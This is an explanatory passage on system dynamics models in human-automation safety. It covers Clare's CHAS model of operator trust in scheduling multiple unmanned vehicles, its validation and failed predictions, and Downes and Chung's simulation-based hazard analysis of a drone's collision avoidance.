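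In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested three rates of replanning on an existing simulator. They found that rapid replanning could raise workload and make the whole system perform worse. This supports the direction of the overload effect, but it doesn't establish how sharply the operator's usefulness should fall between 70% and 100%.

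### Following a fall in performance

The modules form three feedback loops. In the balancing loop, which Clare calls "Trust in Automation", a slower search lowers the operator's trust, so the operator intervenes more and the search speeds up again. The other two loops are reinforcing and can undermine that recovery, one through expectations and the other through overload.

Suppose the vehicles are covering 3.0 cells a second, as the operator expects, and trust has settled at 83%. The search rate then drops to 2.1, perhaps because the vehicles keep searching the same places. The table shows how the operator responds, using the average operator's delays. The calculation holds the rate at 2.1 after the drop to isolate that response.

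| Minutes after the drop | Perceived rate (cells/s) | Expected rate (cells/s) | Gap | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0% | 83% |
| 2.5 | 2.48 | 2.87 | 14% | 78% |
| 5 | 2.16 | 2.53 | 15% | 67% |
| 7.5 | 2.11 | 2.31 | 9% | 63% |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.20 | 4% | 65% |

After one minute the operator has perceived only about an eighth of the drop. The gap peaks at roughly 16% after four minutes and then closes, although the vehicles are searching no faster, because the operator has come to expect less (the expectations loop). With lower expectations, the operator sees the scheduler as capable again, regains trust in it, and has less reason to step in. Unlike NASA's managers, who became complacent because nothing had gone wrong, this operator gets used to a drop in performance that has already happened.

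The response is also too weak to help much. Even when trust is at its lowest, the operator creates only 2.2 search tasks every two minutes instead of 2.0. This improves the operator's contribution by about 0.2 cells a second, compared with a loss of 0.9 cells a second.

If only the trust delay changes, from 410 seconds to the best group's 60, trust falls to about 44% within five minutes and the operator creates three search tasks every two minutes. The contribution rises from −0.7 to +0.8 cells a second, enough to make up for the whole loss while most of the map is still unsearched. In a full simulation, the faster search would restore some trust and weaken this response, but the comparison shows why Clare thought quick adjustment was so important.

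Whether the extra tasks help depends on how busy the operator already is. Three search tasks every two minutes, with the replans they bring, take up 25% of the operator's time. If other duties take 30%, the total is 55% and the tasks have their full effect. If other duties take 60%, the total is 85% and the overload factor multiplies the tasks' benefit by 0.4. The vehicles still seem slow to the operator, who loses more trust in them and creates even more tasks, each of which now helps less.

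Clare demonstrated this "vicious cycle" with two simulations that differed only in how much other work the operator had. Workload stayed near 50% in one and above 75% in the other. In the busier run, overload began to outweigh the benefit of extra search tasks after about 150 seconds, but the operator kept creating more of them as their value declined. Clare put the tipping point for that run at about 80% workload. The busier operator's vehicles covered less ground, but not dramatically less, because they keep searching even when the operator's guidance doesn't help.

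### Too much trust and too little

The same equations show how performance suffers when trust is very low or very high. The table gives their results for the start of a mission, before any cell has been searched, with every setting except trust kept at the average operator's value.

| Trust | Search tasks per two minutes | Workload | Operator's contribution (cells/s) | Total search speed (cells/s) |
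|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.3 | 90% | +0.2 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 85% | +0.8 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 5.0 | 71% | +1.9 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 52% | +0.1 | 3.0 |
| 88% | 1.9 | 46% | −0.7 | 2.2 |

An operator with no trust is so busy creating tasks and checking schedules that most of the work is wasted, while one with 88% trust has plenty of time but lets the vehicles continue their short-sighted search.

Clare ran the full model with starting trust from 0 to 100%, in steps of one percentage point, and found the best coverage at about 25–50%. A starting trust of 50% does better in those runs than the table suggests, since trust usually falls as the mission goes on and interventions become more frequent. Clare concedes that "25–50% trust" has no practical meaning in itself. The useful result is the corresponding rate of 3.5 to 5.5 interventions every two minutes.

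*Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, by Gao, Clare and colleagues, reports a related pattern among people controlling search robots. Those who rarely took manual control performed worst, and those who took it most often did no better than those who took it moderately often.

The case against too little trust is based on less data than the smooth curve suggests. The experiment behind the model did not measure trust, so Clare used operators' satisfaction with the scheduler's plans as a substitute, dividing their ratings on a five-point scale by five. The lowest possible rating therefore counts as 20% trust, but overload in the table is serious only below 25%, where the curve is almost entirely extrapolated. Operators also gave their ratings after each mission, so some may have been dissatisfied because they had needed to intervene so often, whereas the model includes only the effect of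 low trust on intervention.

The curve also has a problem at the high-trust end. If an operator creates no search tasks, it gives a contribution of almost −1 and a search speed of 1.9, but the obedient operator created none and the vehicles' search speed was 2.9. Clare drew the curve from the averages of three groups (all missions, the best and the worst), and the worst group created 2.4 search tasks every two minutes but still did worse than the obedient operator. Something other than a shortage of search tasks must have held those operators back. One possible cause is slow decisions, since they spent an average of 7.7 seconds on each new plan, against 4.5 in the best group.

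This doesn't overturn the finding about excessive trust, because an operator who leaves the scheduler alone still gives up the gains that the best operators achieved. But the curve also assumes that such an operator makes the vehicles slower than they would be with no guidance, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### What a designer can change

Clare intended CHAS for people designing new versions of existing systems, who would otherwise have to test each idea on human operators. They can change four groups of settings:

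- The mission: the size of the area, and how much time other duties take.
- The automation: how fast the vehicles search unaided, and how they respond to more frequent intervention.
- The interface: how long it takes to create a search task or consider a new schedule, and how many replans each task needs.
- The operator: starting trust and expectations, the three delays, and the workload at which performance begins to suffer. A designer would influence these through training, selection or better displays.

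For each combination, the model gives values throughout the mission for the area covered, the operator's trust, the rates of search tasks and replanning, and the workload. The designer can therefore see a brief peak in workload that an average would hide.

In one example, Clare changed the workload at which overload begins. Operators who could cope with workloads up to 90% did best with about six interventions every two minutes, and those who began to struggle at 50% did best with about 4.5. The difference in area covered was small, which suggests this design would work for operators of varying ability.

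The goals of low workload and good coverage can conflict. Clare ran the model many times with randomly varied operators to find what would keep half of them below 70% workload throughout the mission. This required a starting trust of 80–100%. A designer who looked only at workload might therefore train operators to trust the scheduler almost completely, even though coverage was best when starting trust was 25–50%. Cutting the time needed to consider a schedule would be a better way to reduce workload, because it does not require operators to do less to guide the vehicles.

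The right amount of trust also depends on the automation. Some groups of vehicles need time to settle after each instruction, and frequent commands disrupt them. When Clare replaced the curve for search tasks with one that turned downwards at high rates, coverage dropped sharply for operators whose starting trust was below 50%. For such vehicles, advice to intervene often would be wrong. Designers need data on how their system responds to operators before relying on such a result, so Clare limits the model to gradual changes in existing systems.

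### From area searched to accident risk

CHAS calculates only one measure of mission performance, the number of cells searched, although the mission's purpose is to find and track targets. Clare chose this measure partly because it changes continuously and partly because operators' behaviour differed between missions with high and low coverage. Clare found no significant difference in operators' behaviour between the missions that found the most targets and those that found the fewest. The group of missions with the highest coverage also did not find significantly more targets than the group with the lowest. A policy that improves coverage in the model may therefore do little to help find and track targets.

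The model does not estimate accident risk, and no variable represents a collision or an attack on the wrong target. Clare also left out vehicle losses, equipment failures, communication delays, weather and safety rules such as minimum separation distances. The model tracks how long an operator takes to identify a target or approve a launch, but not whether the decision is correct. Missions last twenty minutes, which is too short to show slower dangers such as loss of skill.

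An analyst could still use CHAS as one part of a safety study. In STPA terms, one unsafe control action would be "operator approves a launch against a wrongly identified target". The simulation could show when the operator is likely to be busiest or slowest to notice a change. The study would also need measurements of how often operators misidentify targets at different workloads, and an estimate of how often such a mistake would result in a missile launch.

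Without those measurements, better performance doesn't show that risk is lower. Risk may even rise as performance improves. A starting trust of 25% gives the fastest search in the table above, but it also puts workload at 71% in the opening minutes, when most targets appear and the operator has to decide which are hostile.

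## Testing the unmanned-vehicle model, and a related model of search robots

Clare ran the usual system dynamics tests on CHAS, then ran an experiment with 48 new operators to see whether the model could predict their performance. CHAS matched old data closely, but its predictions were much less accurate. Clare tried three changes to training and display, and across the whole group none had the predicted effect on the area searched.

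### Checks on the equations

The early checks needed no new data. Modelling software confirmed that the units agreed in every equation, which ruled out equations with no physical meaning. Clare also doubled and halved the model's time step, originally an eighth of a second, and tried a different integration method. The results stayed the same, so the model's curves are not artefacts of the calculation.

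For an extreme-conditions test, Clare set the vehicles' search speed to twelve times its normal value. Coverage quickly reached 100% and stopped there. Coverage above 100% would have meant failure, but that was hardly possible, because the search rate in CHAS falls to zero as the unsearched area runs out.

Clare also listed what the model calculates, what it takes as input and what it leaves out, and compared the list with topics from earlier research, such as trust, workload and learning. CHAS covered all of these topics, at least in simple form. Whether a model passes this check depends on its purpose. Leaving out collisions and mistaken attacks is reasonable in a model of how much area the vehicles search, but would disqualify a model of accidents.

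### Fitting the original missions

Clare next compared CHAS with the 60 missions that had guided its design, fitting the model once to all the missions, once to the best group and once to the worst. Each time, software adjusted six settings, including starting trust and the delays, and three others came directly from measurements of the group.

R² here measures how closely the ups and downs of the simulation follow those of the data, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). For area searched, R² was about 0.98 or higher in all three groups, and the simulated final area was within 2.7% of the true figure.

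That high R² can't show that the model has the operator's psychology right, because the total area searched can only rise, and almost any rising line would have a high R². Even a straight line has an R² of 0.99 when compared with the curve that CHAS gives for an operator who contributes nothing.

The remaining errors also had a pattern. CHAS underestimated the area searched early in the mission, and its estimate then rose too quickly. In the fit to all missions, its final estimate was within 1.6% of the true area, but its typical error during the mission was about five percentage points.

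The operator's actions were harder for CHAS to reproduce. For search tasks, R² was 0.40 for all missions, 0.35 for the best group and 0.01 for the worst. For replans, it never exceeded 0.04. CHAS correctly showed the best operators intervening more often, but it timed their replans poorly. Clare attributes this to the assumption that each search task brings a fixed number of replans.

These comparisons would have been evidence against CHAS if no plausible settings could reproduce both good and bad missions. They could not directly test the model's assumptions about trust, because nobody had measured trust, expectations or perceived performance during those missions.

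### Busier operators

Clare also used a related data set from an experiment in which 31 other people each flew two ten-minute missions on the same simulator. The vehicles moved five times as fast, there were twice as many targets, and operators received 71% more chat messages. The simulator prompted them to consider a new schedule every 30 seconds in one mission and every 45 seconds in the other.

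Clare made one change to the model's structure, replacing the fixed number of replans per search task with the rate set by the prompts. Clare also refitted the operator's settings and the vehicles' unaided search speed. The fitted speed was ten times the original, although the vehicles moved only five times as fast, so this setting must also reflect other differences between the experiments.

This data set was the first serious test of the overload loop, since workload had stayed below 70% in the simulation of the average original mission. Operators with 30-second prompts spent almost the whole mission above 70%. They intervened more than operators with 45-second prompts but did not search significantly more ground. A large gain from the extra interventions would have been evidence against the overload loop.

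CHAS reproduced the lack of gain, with final errors of about 3%. Overload is a reasonable explanation for the lack of gain, but another is that the extra schedules may have been no better than the ones they replaced. The model's R² for search tasks was high, at 0.78 and 0.96, but a ten-minute mission contains only five two-minute counts, and the software could adjust about as many settings to fit them.

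### Search robots

The outside data set came from a simulated search of a building after a disaster. Operators worked in pairs to watch the cameras of 24 robots and mark the positions of 34 victims. The robots planned their own routes, but an operator could take manual control of one robot at a time. Each pair completed three 25-minute trials in the same building, with the victims in different places.

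Gao and colleagues, who included Clare, had already built a separate system dynamics model from these data. They found that operators spent more time in manual control in later trials. Many operators complained afterwards that the robots kept returning to explored areas and missed others. Gao and colleagues concluded that the operators had lost trust in the route planner. Practice may also explain some of the increase, because operators were getting to know the building and the controls.

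The researchers sorted 144 trials by how often the operator took control, and set aside seven unusual ones. This left groups with low, medium and high use of manual control. The low group did worst, and the high group felt more time pressure than the medium group without finding more victims.

Their model is simpler than CHAS. The operator judges the robots against a fixed expectation:

perceived capability = current rate of finding victims / expected rate

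Trust, intervention and overload then work much as they do in CHAS. The effect on the search is:

operator's contribution = (number of manual interventions / base number) × overload factor

Unlike CHAS, the model has no loop in which the operator comes to expect less.

Gao and colleagues first fitted the model roughly to the average operator, then changed only two settings to represent the three groups:

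| Use of manual control | Starting trust | Trust delay | Error in final number of victims | R² for manual interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 30 minutes | 2.3% | 0.41 |
| Medium | 60% | 60 minutes | 1.7% | 0.81 |
| Low | 95% | 90 minutes | 0.4% | 0.20 |

The model matches three groups to within 2.3% using only two settings, but the researchers chose those settings to fit each group. Every trust delay is also longer than the trial. If perceived capability stayed constant, trust would close only 57% of the gap between them by the end of the trial in the high group, and 24% in the low group. The simulated groups therefore behave differently largely because they start with different levels of trust. Nobody had measured the real operators' trust, so the model shows only that differences in trust could explain their behaviour. Gao and colleagues do not claim that these two settings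 are the only or best explanation.

Clare used the same trials and the same three groups for the outside test of CHAS. The data came from a different simulator, but Clare was already familiar with them. Clare adapted the model by using victims in place of map cells and manual interventions in place of search tasks, removing replanning, and re-estimating the curves from the new data. This version came within 1.2% of the final number of victims in every group. Its typical error in the number of manual interventions was less than half that of the earlier model.

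The outside test showed that the loops in CHAS can, after refitting, describe a system other than the simulator Clare designed them for. But a designer without data from the new system would not know which settings to use.

The table compares the three fits of CHAS. The ranges run across the groups in each data set.

| Data set | Error in final performance | R² for area or victims | R² for search tasks or manual interventions | R² for workload |
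|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original missions (30 people) | 0.8–2.7% | 0.977–0.988 | 0.01–0.40 | 0.50–0.70 |
| Busier missions (31 people) | 2.8–3.3% | 0.938–0.955 | 0.78–0.96 | 0.36–0.37 |
| Search robots (137 trials) | 0.1–1.2% | 0.989–0.998 | 0.23–0.96 | No comparison |

### Varying the settings

The sensitivity analysis tested whether small measurement errors could make the model unreliable. Clare raised and lowered 21 settings by 10%, one at a time, and the final area searched never changed by more than 7%. The two most influential settings were the vehicles' unaided speed and the number of search tasks needed before the operator's guidance starts to help. Raising or lowering starting trust by 10% changed the area searched by about 3%.

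Five settings that determine workload had almost no effect on the area searched. The simulated operator never became overloaded in these runs, so the overload loop stayed inactive. The analysis therefore could not show that workload is unimportant, or reveal a fault in the loop.

A 10% change is also small compared with the uncertainty in some settings. For example, the fitted trust delay was more than seven times as long for the worst group as for the best.

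Clare then ran 1,000 simulations, randomly varying four settings over ranges based on real operators. The average results from the experiment mostly fell within the middle half of the simulated results. This is a lenient test, because a group's average should lie near the middle of the individual results.

### Why prediction is a harder test

For all three data sets, Clare knew how the missions had turned out before choosing the settings, so a model with the wrong causes might have fitted just as well. For example, the two models of the search robots both closely matched the number of victims, despite having different loops and settings.

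To make a prediction, the modeller has to choose the settings and commit to a result before the operators start, and can't adjust the settings afterwards to match what the operators did. Correctly predicting a change is even more impressive, because anyone can predict that the next group will perform much like the last.

### The experiment with new operators

Clare recruited 48 students and researchers at MIT, five of whom had military experience. Each flew two twenty-minute missions with the original simulator. Clare used CHAS to predict the effect of three changes:

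- Priming before the task: after training, 16 people read quotations from earlier users praising the scheduler, 16 read complaints about it, and 16 read nothing. Clare assumed that praise would raise starting trust by 12% and complaints would lower it by 23%, based on how satisfied the quoted users had been.
- Priming during the task: a graph compared the area searched so far with a red line, which the training described as the average of previous users. Half the operators saw the results of the best earlier group, ending at 77%, and half saw those of the worst, ending at 53%. Clare assumed that the high line would raise starting expectations by 56%.
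- Delayed information: in one of each operator's two missions, the graph ran two minutes late.

CHAS predicted that complaints and the high line would both improve the search, because operators who trusted the scheduler less would guide the vehicles more. It predicted that the delay would make the search slightly worse.

| Change | Predicted area searched | Result across all operators |
|---|---|---|
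| Complaints, nothing or praise | 68.6%, 62.7% or 60.3% | No significant difference (p = 0.98) |
| High line or low line | 67.5% or 62.7% | No significant difference (p = 0.96) |
| Delayed or prompt graph | 63.1% or 66.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.49) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the change had no effect. Values this high give no support to the predictions. Operators searched 63.0% of the area on average, close to the model's baseline of 62.7%. But the average in the earlier experiment was 61.7%, so assuming no change would have been nearly as accurate, without a model.

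### What went wrong with the predictions

The prediction failed partly because the priming did not change trust as Clare had assumed. Clare's assumed figures implied that people who read praise would start with 45% more trust than people who read complaints, but their ratings before the missions differed by only 21%. Praise raised trust compared with reading nothing, but complaints did not significantly lower it. The experiment therefore contradicts Clare's prediction, but it is a weaker test of the equations that link trust to performance.

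Complaints may have had a more serious effect. In 14 of the 96 missions, the operator destroyed a friendly target or fired when the rules forbade it. People who had read complaints flew 11 of those 14 missions, whereas an even split would have given them four or five. They were also slower to answer two of the chat questions that Clare used to measure spare attention. Clare suspects they had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood the rules.

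Clare did not predict this result and measured many other outcomes, so the result needs to be replicated. But it shows the danger of using area searched as the measure of success. The recommendation from CHAS was to lower trust, and the model has no variable for an attack on the wrong target.

Clare intended the high line to raise operators' expectations of how well the system would perform, but operators who saw it rated their expectations lower. Of this group, 79% wrote about pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of those who saw the low line. Some felt that the search was out of their control.

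Clare later reran the model with expectations set only 13% higher for operators who saw the high line, and the results were close to the data. This value was again fitted after the data were known, and it is an odd choice because those operators had reported lower expectations.

Clare had warned beforehand that the effect of the delay might be too small to detect. Operators could also judge their progress from the map, which showed without delay where the vehicles had recently searched. The delay did seem to harm other parts of the task. Operators correctly updated the status of 53% of the unknown targets they had found when the graph was delayed, and 71% when it was not.

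### Measuring trust during the mission

The experiment also provided the first direct evidence on the model's harder-to-observe variables. Every two minutes, operators rated the system's performance, the performance they expected and their trust in the scheduler. Trust and perceived performance declined during the mission. Expectations fell more slowly, which is consistent with the idea that people adjust them after a delay.

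The best missions also followed the pattern Clare had proposed. Their operators began with fairly low trust that stayed low, while operators in the worst missions began with more trust and lost it over time. The two groups differed in how their trust changed, but not significantly in their average trust.

The model agrees less well with the ratings on the gap between expected and perceived performance. In the ratings, this gap grew during the missions, reaching about 10%. In CHAS, the average operator's fitted expectations start so high that the simulated gap is at least 50% at first, then shrinks as expectations fall. The ratings use a seven-point scale and the model uses cells per second, but the gaps still move in opposite directions. This is another reason to treat the fitted expectations only as values that make the simulation fit the data.

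### The result for frequent gamers

Clare found no overall effect of priming on the area searched, then looked separately at the 18 people who played computer or video games at least once a week. There was some reason to do this, because gamers had been less busy during the missions and more of them happened to be in the low-line group. Of the 18, five had read complaints, six had read praise and seven had read nothing.

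Gamers who had read complaints searched 66.0% of the area on average, and those who had read praise searched 59.6%. CHAS had predicted 68.6% and 60.3%.

Clare attributes the result to gamers' tendency to trust automation too much. They started with more trust than the other operators, and reading praise encouraged them to leave the scheduler alone. Gamers who had read complaints trusted it less during the mission, created more search tasks and replanned more often. They behaved much like the best operators in the original experiment. This agreement between trust, behaviour and performance is the best evidence for the finding.

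However, the comparison involves only 11 people, and its p-value of 0.086 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Clare also appears to have counted their 22 missions as independent results, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Even if the missions were independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −1 to +14 percentage points.

Clare also chose the subgroup after seeing the data, and researchers who divide a group in enough ways will usually find some subgroup that seems to respond. Since complaints and praise produced almost the same result across all operators, the nongamers who read complaints must have searched slightly less than those who read praise. This is the opposite of the prediction, although the difference among nongamers was not significant.

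The gamers' trust ratings do not match the assumptions behind the prediction either. CHAS assumed that complaints would reduce starting trust by 23%. Before the missions, gamers who had read complaints reported about 3% more trust than unprimed gamers, who had read nothing. During the missions, their average trust fell to about 8% below that of the unprimed gamers.

Clare's analysis of the nongamers raises a further doubt about CHAS. Fifteen began with high trust and four with low trust, but the two groups did not differ significantly in search tasks, replans or area searched. Four people are too few to rule out an effect, but nothing in CHAS explains why starting trust should affect only gamers.

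The 10% result is therefore worth testing in another experiment, but it is far too weak to justify training real operators to distrust their software. Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) published the finding in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. Their abstract gives the 10% figure and describes a "substantial impact" on performance, but omits the size of the subgroup and the lack of effect on area searched across all 48 operators.

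### Replication and other models

Wang and Kosowski, at Australia's defence science organisation, rebuilt CHAS and obtained "similar outputs" when they used the published inputs. This shows that Clare described the equations well enough for others to rebuild the model. But they did not test it on new operators, so the replication adds no evidence that the model's account of trust is correct.

They recommend that builders of combat simulations include trust and workload, and suggest starting from the CHAS equations. They also warn that the settings apply only to the cases they came from, and that most of the research they reviewed came from the same MIT group.

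*A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* (2019) includes a trade-off that CHAS leaves out. An automated aid may be fast but unreliable, or accurate but slow, and the model represents how people weigh speed against accuracy when deciding whether to rely on it, and how this affects their trust. The researchers calibrated and evaluated the model with data from 33 people who used an automated aid to supervise a swarm of robots. It closely matched how often people relied on the aid and how many targets they collected. Because the calibration and evaluation used the same experiment, the result doesn't show how well the model would predict behaviour on a different task.

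Poornikoo and Øvergård (2023), in *Model evaluation in human factors and ergonomics (HFE) sciences*, compared models of trust in automation. They found that computational models are easier to test and better at prediction than purely conceptual ones, but include only some of the causes of trust. For example, the high line in Clare's experiment frustrated operators and reduced their confidence, but CHAS has no variable for either.

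Clare also compared CHAS with a discrete-event model, in which tasks queue for the operator's attention and the simulation jumps from one event to the next. The discrete-event model can draw a new decision time for every replan, whereas CHAS uses one average time throughout a mission. This makes discrete-event models well suited to estimating how long an urgent task might wait.

Wang and Kosowski found that the discrete-event models of unmanned vehicles in their review did not represent learning and included trust only indirectly, through how often the operator chose to intervene. They note that such models generally need much more data than system dynamics models. If someone measures trust, system dynamics is the more natural choice for studying how it changes during a mission.

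None of these studies reports that anyone used CHAS or the search-robot model to design, approve or operate a fielded system. When Clare ran the experiment, having one person supervise a team of such vehicles was still a futuristic idea, so there were no experienced operators to recruit.

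## An unmanned aircraft that must avoid other traffic

CHAS has no variable for a collision, but *Hazards in Advising Autonomy* (Downes and Chung, 2011) is entirely about avoiding collisions. Clive Downes of the defence company BAE Systems and Paul Chung of Loughborough University wanted a way to find hazards in a drone's "sense and avoid" function, which has to detect other aircraft and steer clear of them. Their simulation covers seconds rather than minutes or years.

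Authorities expected drones to be at least as safe as crewed aircraft before sharing airspace with them. UK policy set no numerical target for this, according to the *Discussion Paper on Sense and Avoid Safety Level Requirements* (2012) by GAPAN, a guild of pilots and navigators. Designers therefore had no official collision rate to work to.

In Downes and Chung's example, a drone flies through uncontrolled airspace in marginal visibility, towards a landmark where pilots report their position. A light aircraft is heading for the same landmark at the same height, and its pilot does not know about the drone. The safety constraint is that the two must stay at least 500 feet apart horizontally.

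### Guidewords

In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Downes and Chung applied HAZOP, the process industry's standard method, to the drone's commands. A HAZOP team combines a guideword, such as "late", with a parameter, such as speed or distance, to produce a deviation to discuss. Their seven guidewords give the deviations below when applied to the command "turn to avoid the other aircraft". Downes and Chung describe only the first deviation in words, so the others are plain readings of the guidewords.

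| Guideword | Deviation from the avoidance command |
|---|---|
| Omission | The drone doesn't turn |
| Commission (wrong) | It makes the wrong turn, or turns when it shouldn't |
| Early | It turns before it needs to, perhaps into a new conflict |
| Late | It turns when too little room is left |
| Less | It turns too gently |
| More | It turns too sharply or too far |
| Conflicting | Two parts of the control software order different turns |

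Downes and Chung treat each deviation as an unsafe control action, as in STPA, and search the control loop for flaws that could cause it. They change the usual loop by linking the drone's loop to the other aircraft's, because separation depends on both, and by dividing the drone's controller into layers with different goals.

To justify combining HAZOP with STAMP, they scored six pairs of hazard methods on how much each pair covers. HAZOP with STAMP had the highest net score, 46, and the pair closest to standard aerospace practice scored zero. They admit that this justification is somewhat subjective. The choice of methods has since become fairly ordinary. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* names HAZOP and STPA as the two most common hazard analyses for autonomous driving.

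### From a missing command to a safety constraint

Downes and Chung's table shows how the analysis handles an omission. The listed cause is the drone's failure to detect the light aircraft at all, so it doesn't turn and the two aircraft come too close. Downes and Chung class the outcome as "safety not assured" and its likelihood as "extremely remote", but give no data for the latter.

The table then lists two proposed safety constraints. The collision avoidance system must be able to keep other aircraft at least 500 feet away, and it must not rely on air traffic control to do so. The matching design decision is to fit the drone with a collision avoidance system.

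The first constraint largely repeats the requirement the analysis started from. The second is more informative because it rules out a design that depends on a controller noticing the conflict. But the table lists an existing set of collision avoidance requirements as the source of both, so the analysis didn't discover either.

A more detailed version of the table lists three flaws in the control loop that could cause the omission. For one flaw, it gives five constraints but a design decision for only one of them. The other four decisions are marked "TBD" (to be determined), as are all the entries for the other two flaws.

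### Simulating the encounter

A table can't show how close the aircraft would come, so Downes and Chung built a simulation of the encounter in two dimensions. The drone's controller has three layers:

- The heading layer keeps the drone on course for its destination.
- The rules layer applies the UK Rules of the Air, under which aircraft meeting head-on both turn right, and an aircraft gives way to traffic converging from its right. It chooses a turn of up to 24 degrees a second.
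- The emergency layer turns the drone away from an imminent collision and overrides the rules layer.

The simulated light aircraft holds its heading unless the rules require it to turn, but in the original scenario the pilot is unaware of the drone and so can't give way to it. Simulations in which both aircraft manoeuvre may therefore make the encounter look safer than it would be.

The modellers can give the drone two faults, an error in its estimate of the distance to the other aircraft and a delay in responding. They set limits on how large the distance error can be before detection becomes implausible, rather than simulating the tracking software that would produce it. If the error is outside any of these limits, the simulated drone misses the threat and usually keeps its heading. This is a simple way to produce an omission, but the result depends on the limits the modellers chose.

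In one encounter, the aircraft started half a nautical mile apart at an angle of 234° and came within 449 feet of each other, which breaches the constraint. When the starting angle was 243°, the emergency layer activated and the closest approach was 1,788 feet, roughly four times as far. Both aircraft manoeuvred legally in each case.

Downes and Chung found five patterns of behaviour in these half-mile encounters. The drone could avoid the other aircraft comfortably, avoid it with reduced separation, lose safe separation because it had no room for a right turn, or override the rules in an emergency. In the fifth pattern, which they had not expected, the two aircraft ended up flying side by side at nearly the same speed. Losing separation for lack of room is an emergent hazard because it can happen while the drone is following its rules correctly.

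### How late is too late?

A simulation can also quantify a guideword such as "late". Suppose the drone and the light aircraft fly straight at each other at 94.25 knots, the speed in Downes and Chung's half-mile encounters. They close at 318 feet a second and would collide in under ten seconds. If the light aircraft never turns and the drone reaches its full turn rate immediately, simple geometry gives the distance at which the drone must start turning to miss by 500 feet.

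| Drone's turn rate | Distance at which it must start turning | Longest delay, starting half a nautical mile apart |
|---|---|---|
| 3° a second | 3,510 ft | Already too late |
| 6° a second | 2,500 ft | 1.7 seconds |
| 12° a second | 1,790 ft | 3.9 seconds |
| 24° a second | 1,300 ft | 5.5 seconds |

When another aircraft approaches head-on and the drone's destination is straight ahead, Downes and Chung's rules layer sets a turn rate of 6° a second. At that rate, a two-second delay would breach the constraint unless the other aircraft also turned or the emergency layer took over.

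With this calculation, engineers can replace "the drone turns late" with a requirement they can test, such as a maximum of 1.7 seconds from the half-mile point to the start of the turn. Downes and Chung's papers do not give such a limit, although their simulation has the necessary parts. A real limit would also have to allow for sensor errors, different speeds and the time the drone takes to roll into the turn.

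### Physical motion in Forrester's notation

"System dynamics" here means physical motion, described in the notation that Forrester and others developed. The published parts of Downes and Chung's model contain positions, headings, speeds and turn rates, but no workforce, backlog or human trust.

The mathematics is the same as for any stock and flow. A heading accumulates turns, and an aircraft's position accumulates its velocity, just as a backlog accumulates alarms. The model also contains feedback, because the drone's turn changes where the other aircraft appears, which changes the next turn. It separates the true situation from the drone's perception of it, much as the NASA model separates actual from perceived risk.

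However, an aerospace engineer could write the same equations without knowing Forrester's method, and the follow-up paper lists Simulink, a general engineering simulator, as another possible tool. Downes and Chung planned to add management, operations and maintenance to the model later. Without them, it can't represent hazards that develop slowly, such as declining maintenance.

### Working back to the design flaw

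The simulation shows the effects of a particular fault, but an engineer who sees the drone behave badly often needs to find out which fault is responsible. For this, Downes and Chung proposed using a Bayesian network, a diagram that links possible causes to their effects with probabilities. When someone enters an observed effect, the network recalculates how likely each cause is.

An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose a team considers two flaws equally likely, a bad distance estimate and slow perception. In simulations, the drone turns five seconds late in 10% of runs with the first flaw and 60% of runs with the second. If the drone then turns five seconds late, and one of these flaws is responsible:

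probability of slow perception = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 86%

No accident records existed for this drone, so Downes and Chung could not learn the network's structure from them, as had been done for a shipping network. They took part of the structure from the HAZOP table instead, with fifteen possible flaws leading to the seven deviations. As the simulated encounter unfolds, they feed in data such as the other aircraft's bearing and the drone's rate of turn, and the network updates the probability of each deviation. The HAZOP team can then use the results to revise the table and choose new encounters to simulate.

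The network can only identify flaws already listed in the table. If the true cause is missing, the network will distribute the blame among the listed causes. Agreement between the network and the simulation would also be weak evidence about a real drone, because the same people designed both.

### A place in the aircraft safety process

Downes and Chung wanted to add this loop to ARP 4754A, a guideline from the standards body SAE International for developing civil aircraft. Its companion, ARP 4761, describes safety assessment methods. Engineers following these guidelines begin with a functional hazard assessment, which lists how each aircraft function could fail and how serious the effects would be. They then check whether the proposed design is safe enough.

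The new loop would be part of the preliminary aircraft safety assessment, while the design can still change. The HAZOP team would list deviations, simulate them, infer the likely flaws and turn the resulting safety constraints into requirements. It would then repeat the process with the revised design.

Neither guideline mentioned HAZOP at the time, although UK guidance already recommended it for air traffic services. Downes and Chung thought drones needed it too, because control of a drone is divided among onboard software, a ground station, a remote operator and air traffic control.

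They object to fault trees because, as Leveson argues, chains of events can't represent indirect and nonlinear relationships. Their simulation supports this. A drone can run out of room for a legal right turn without any component failing, so an analyst has no failed component to put at the bottom of the tree.

Downes and Chung's case against Markov analysis is weaker. In this method, an analyst lists the states a system can be in, such as "both sensors working" and "one sensor failed", and gives the probability of moving between them. Analysts routinely use Markov models to calculate how the probabilities of different states change over time, although Downes and Chung say the method treats the system as closed and in an unchanging equilibrium. A better objection is that the outcome of an encounter depends on continuously changing positions and speeds, which the analyst would have to divide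 into a huge number of states.

They also complain that these methods need a probability for every failure. A Bayesian network needs probabilities too, and here many of them would have to come from expert judgement or the simulation.

Engineers can also use fault trees alongside simulation, as ASSURE (2021), a US research alliance, did in a later study of drones' detect-and-avoid systems. The study used Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly varied conditions.

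### How far the work got

Downes and Chung call their example a "toy-problem". It enforces only one constraint, on horizontal separation. Neither the 2011 simulation nor the follow-up includes a comparison with real encounters.

Their next step was a questionnaire asking specialists to judge the simulated encounters, to see whether experts would foresee the same outcomes without the simulation. If they did, the simulation would add little to an ordinary HAZOP. Otherwise, it might have found something new or might be wrong, and only outside evidence could settle which. *Hazards in advising autonomy* (Downes and Chung, 2012), a third paper with the same main title, described a way to measure the validity of their results, but they had not yet processed the measurements.

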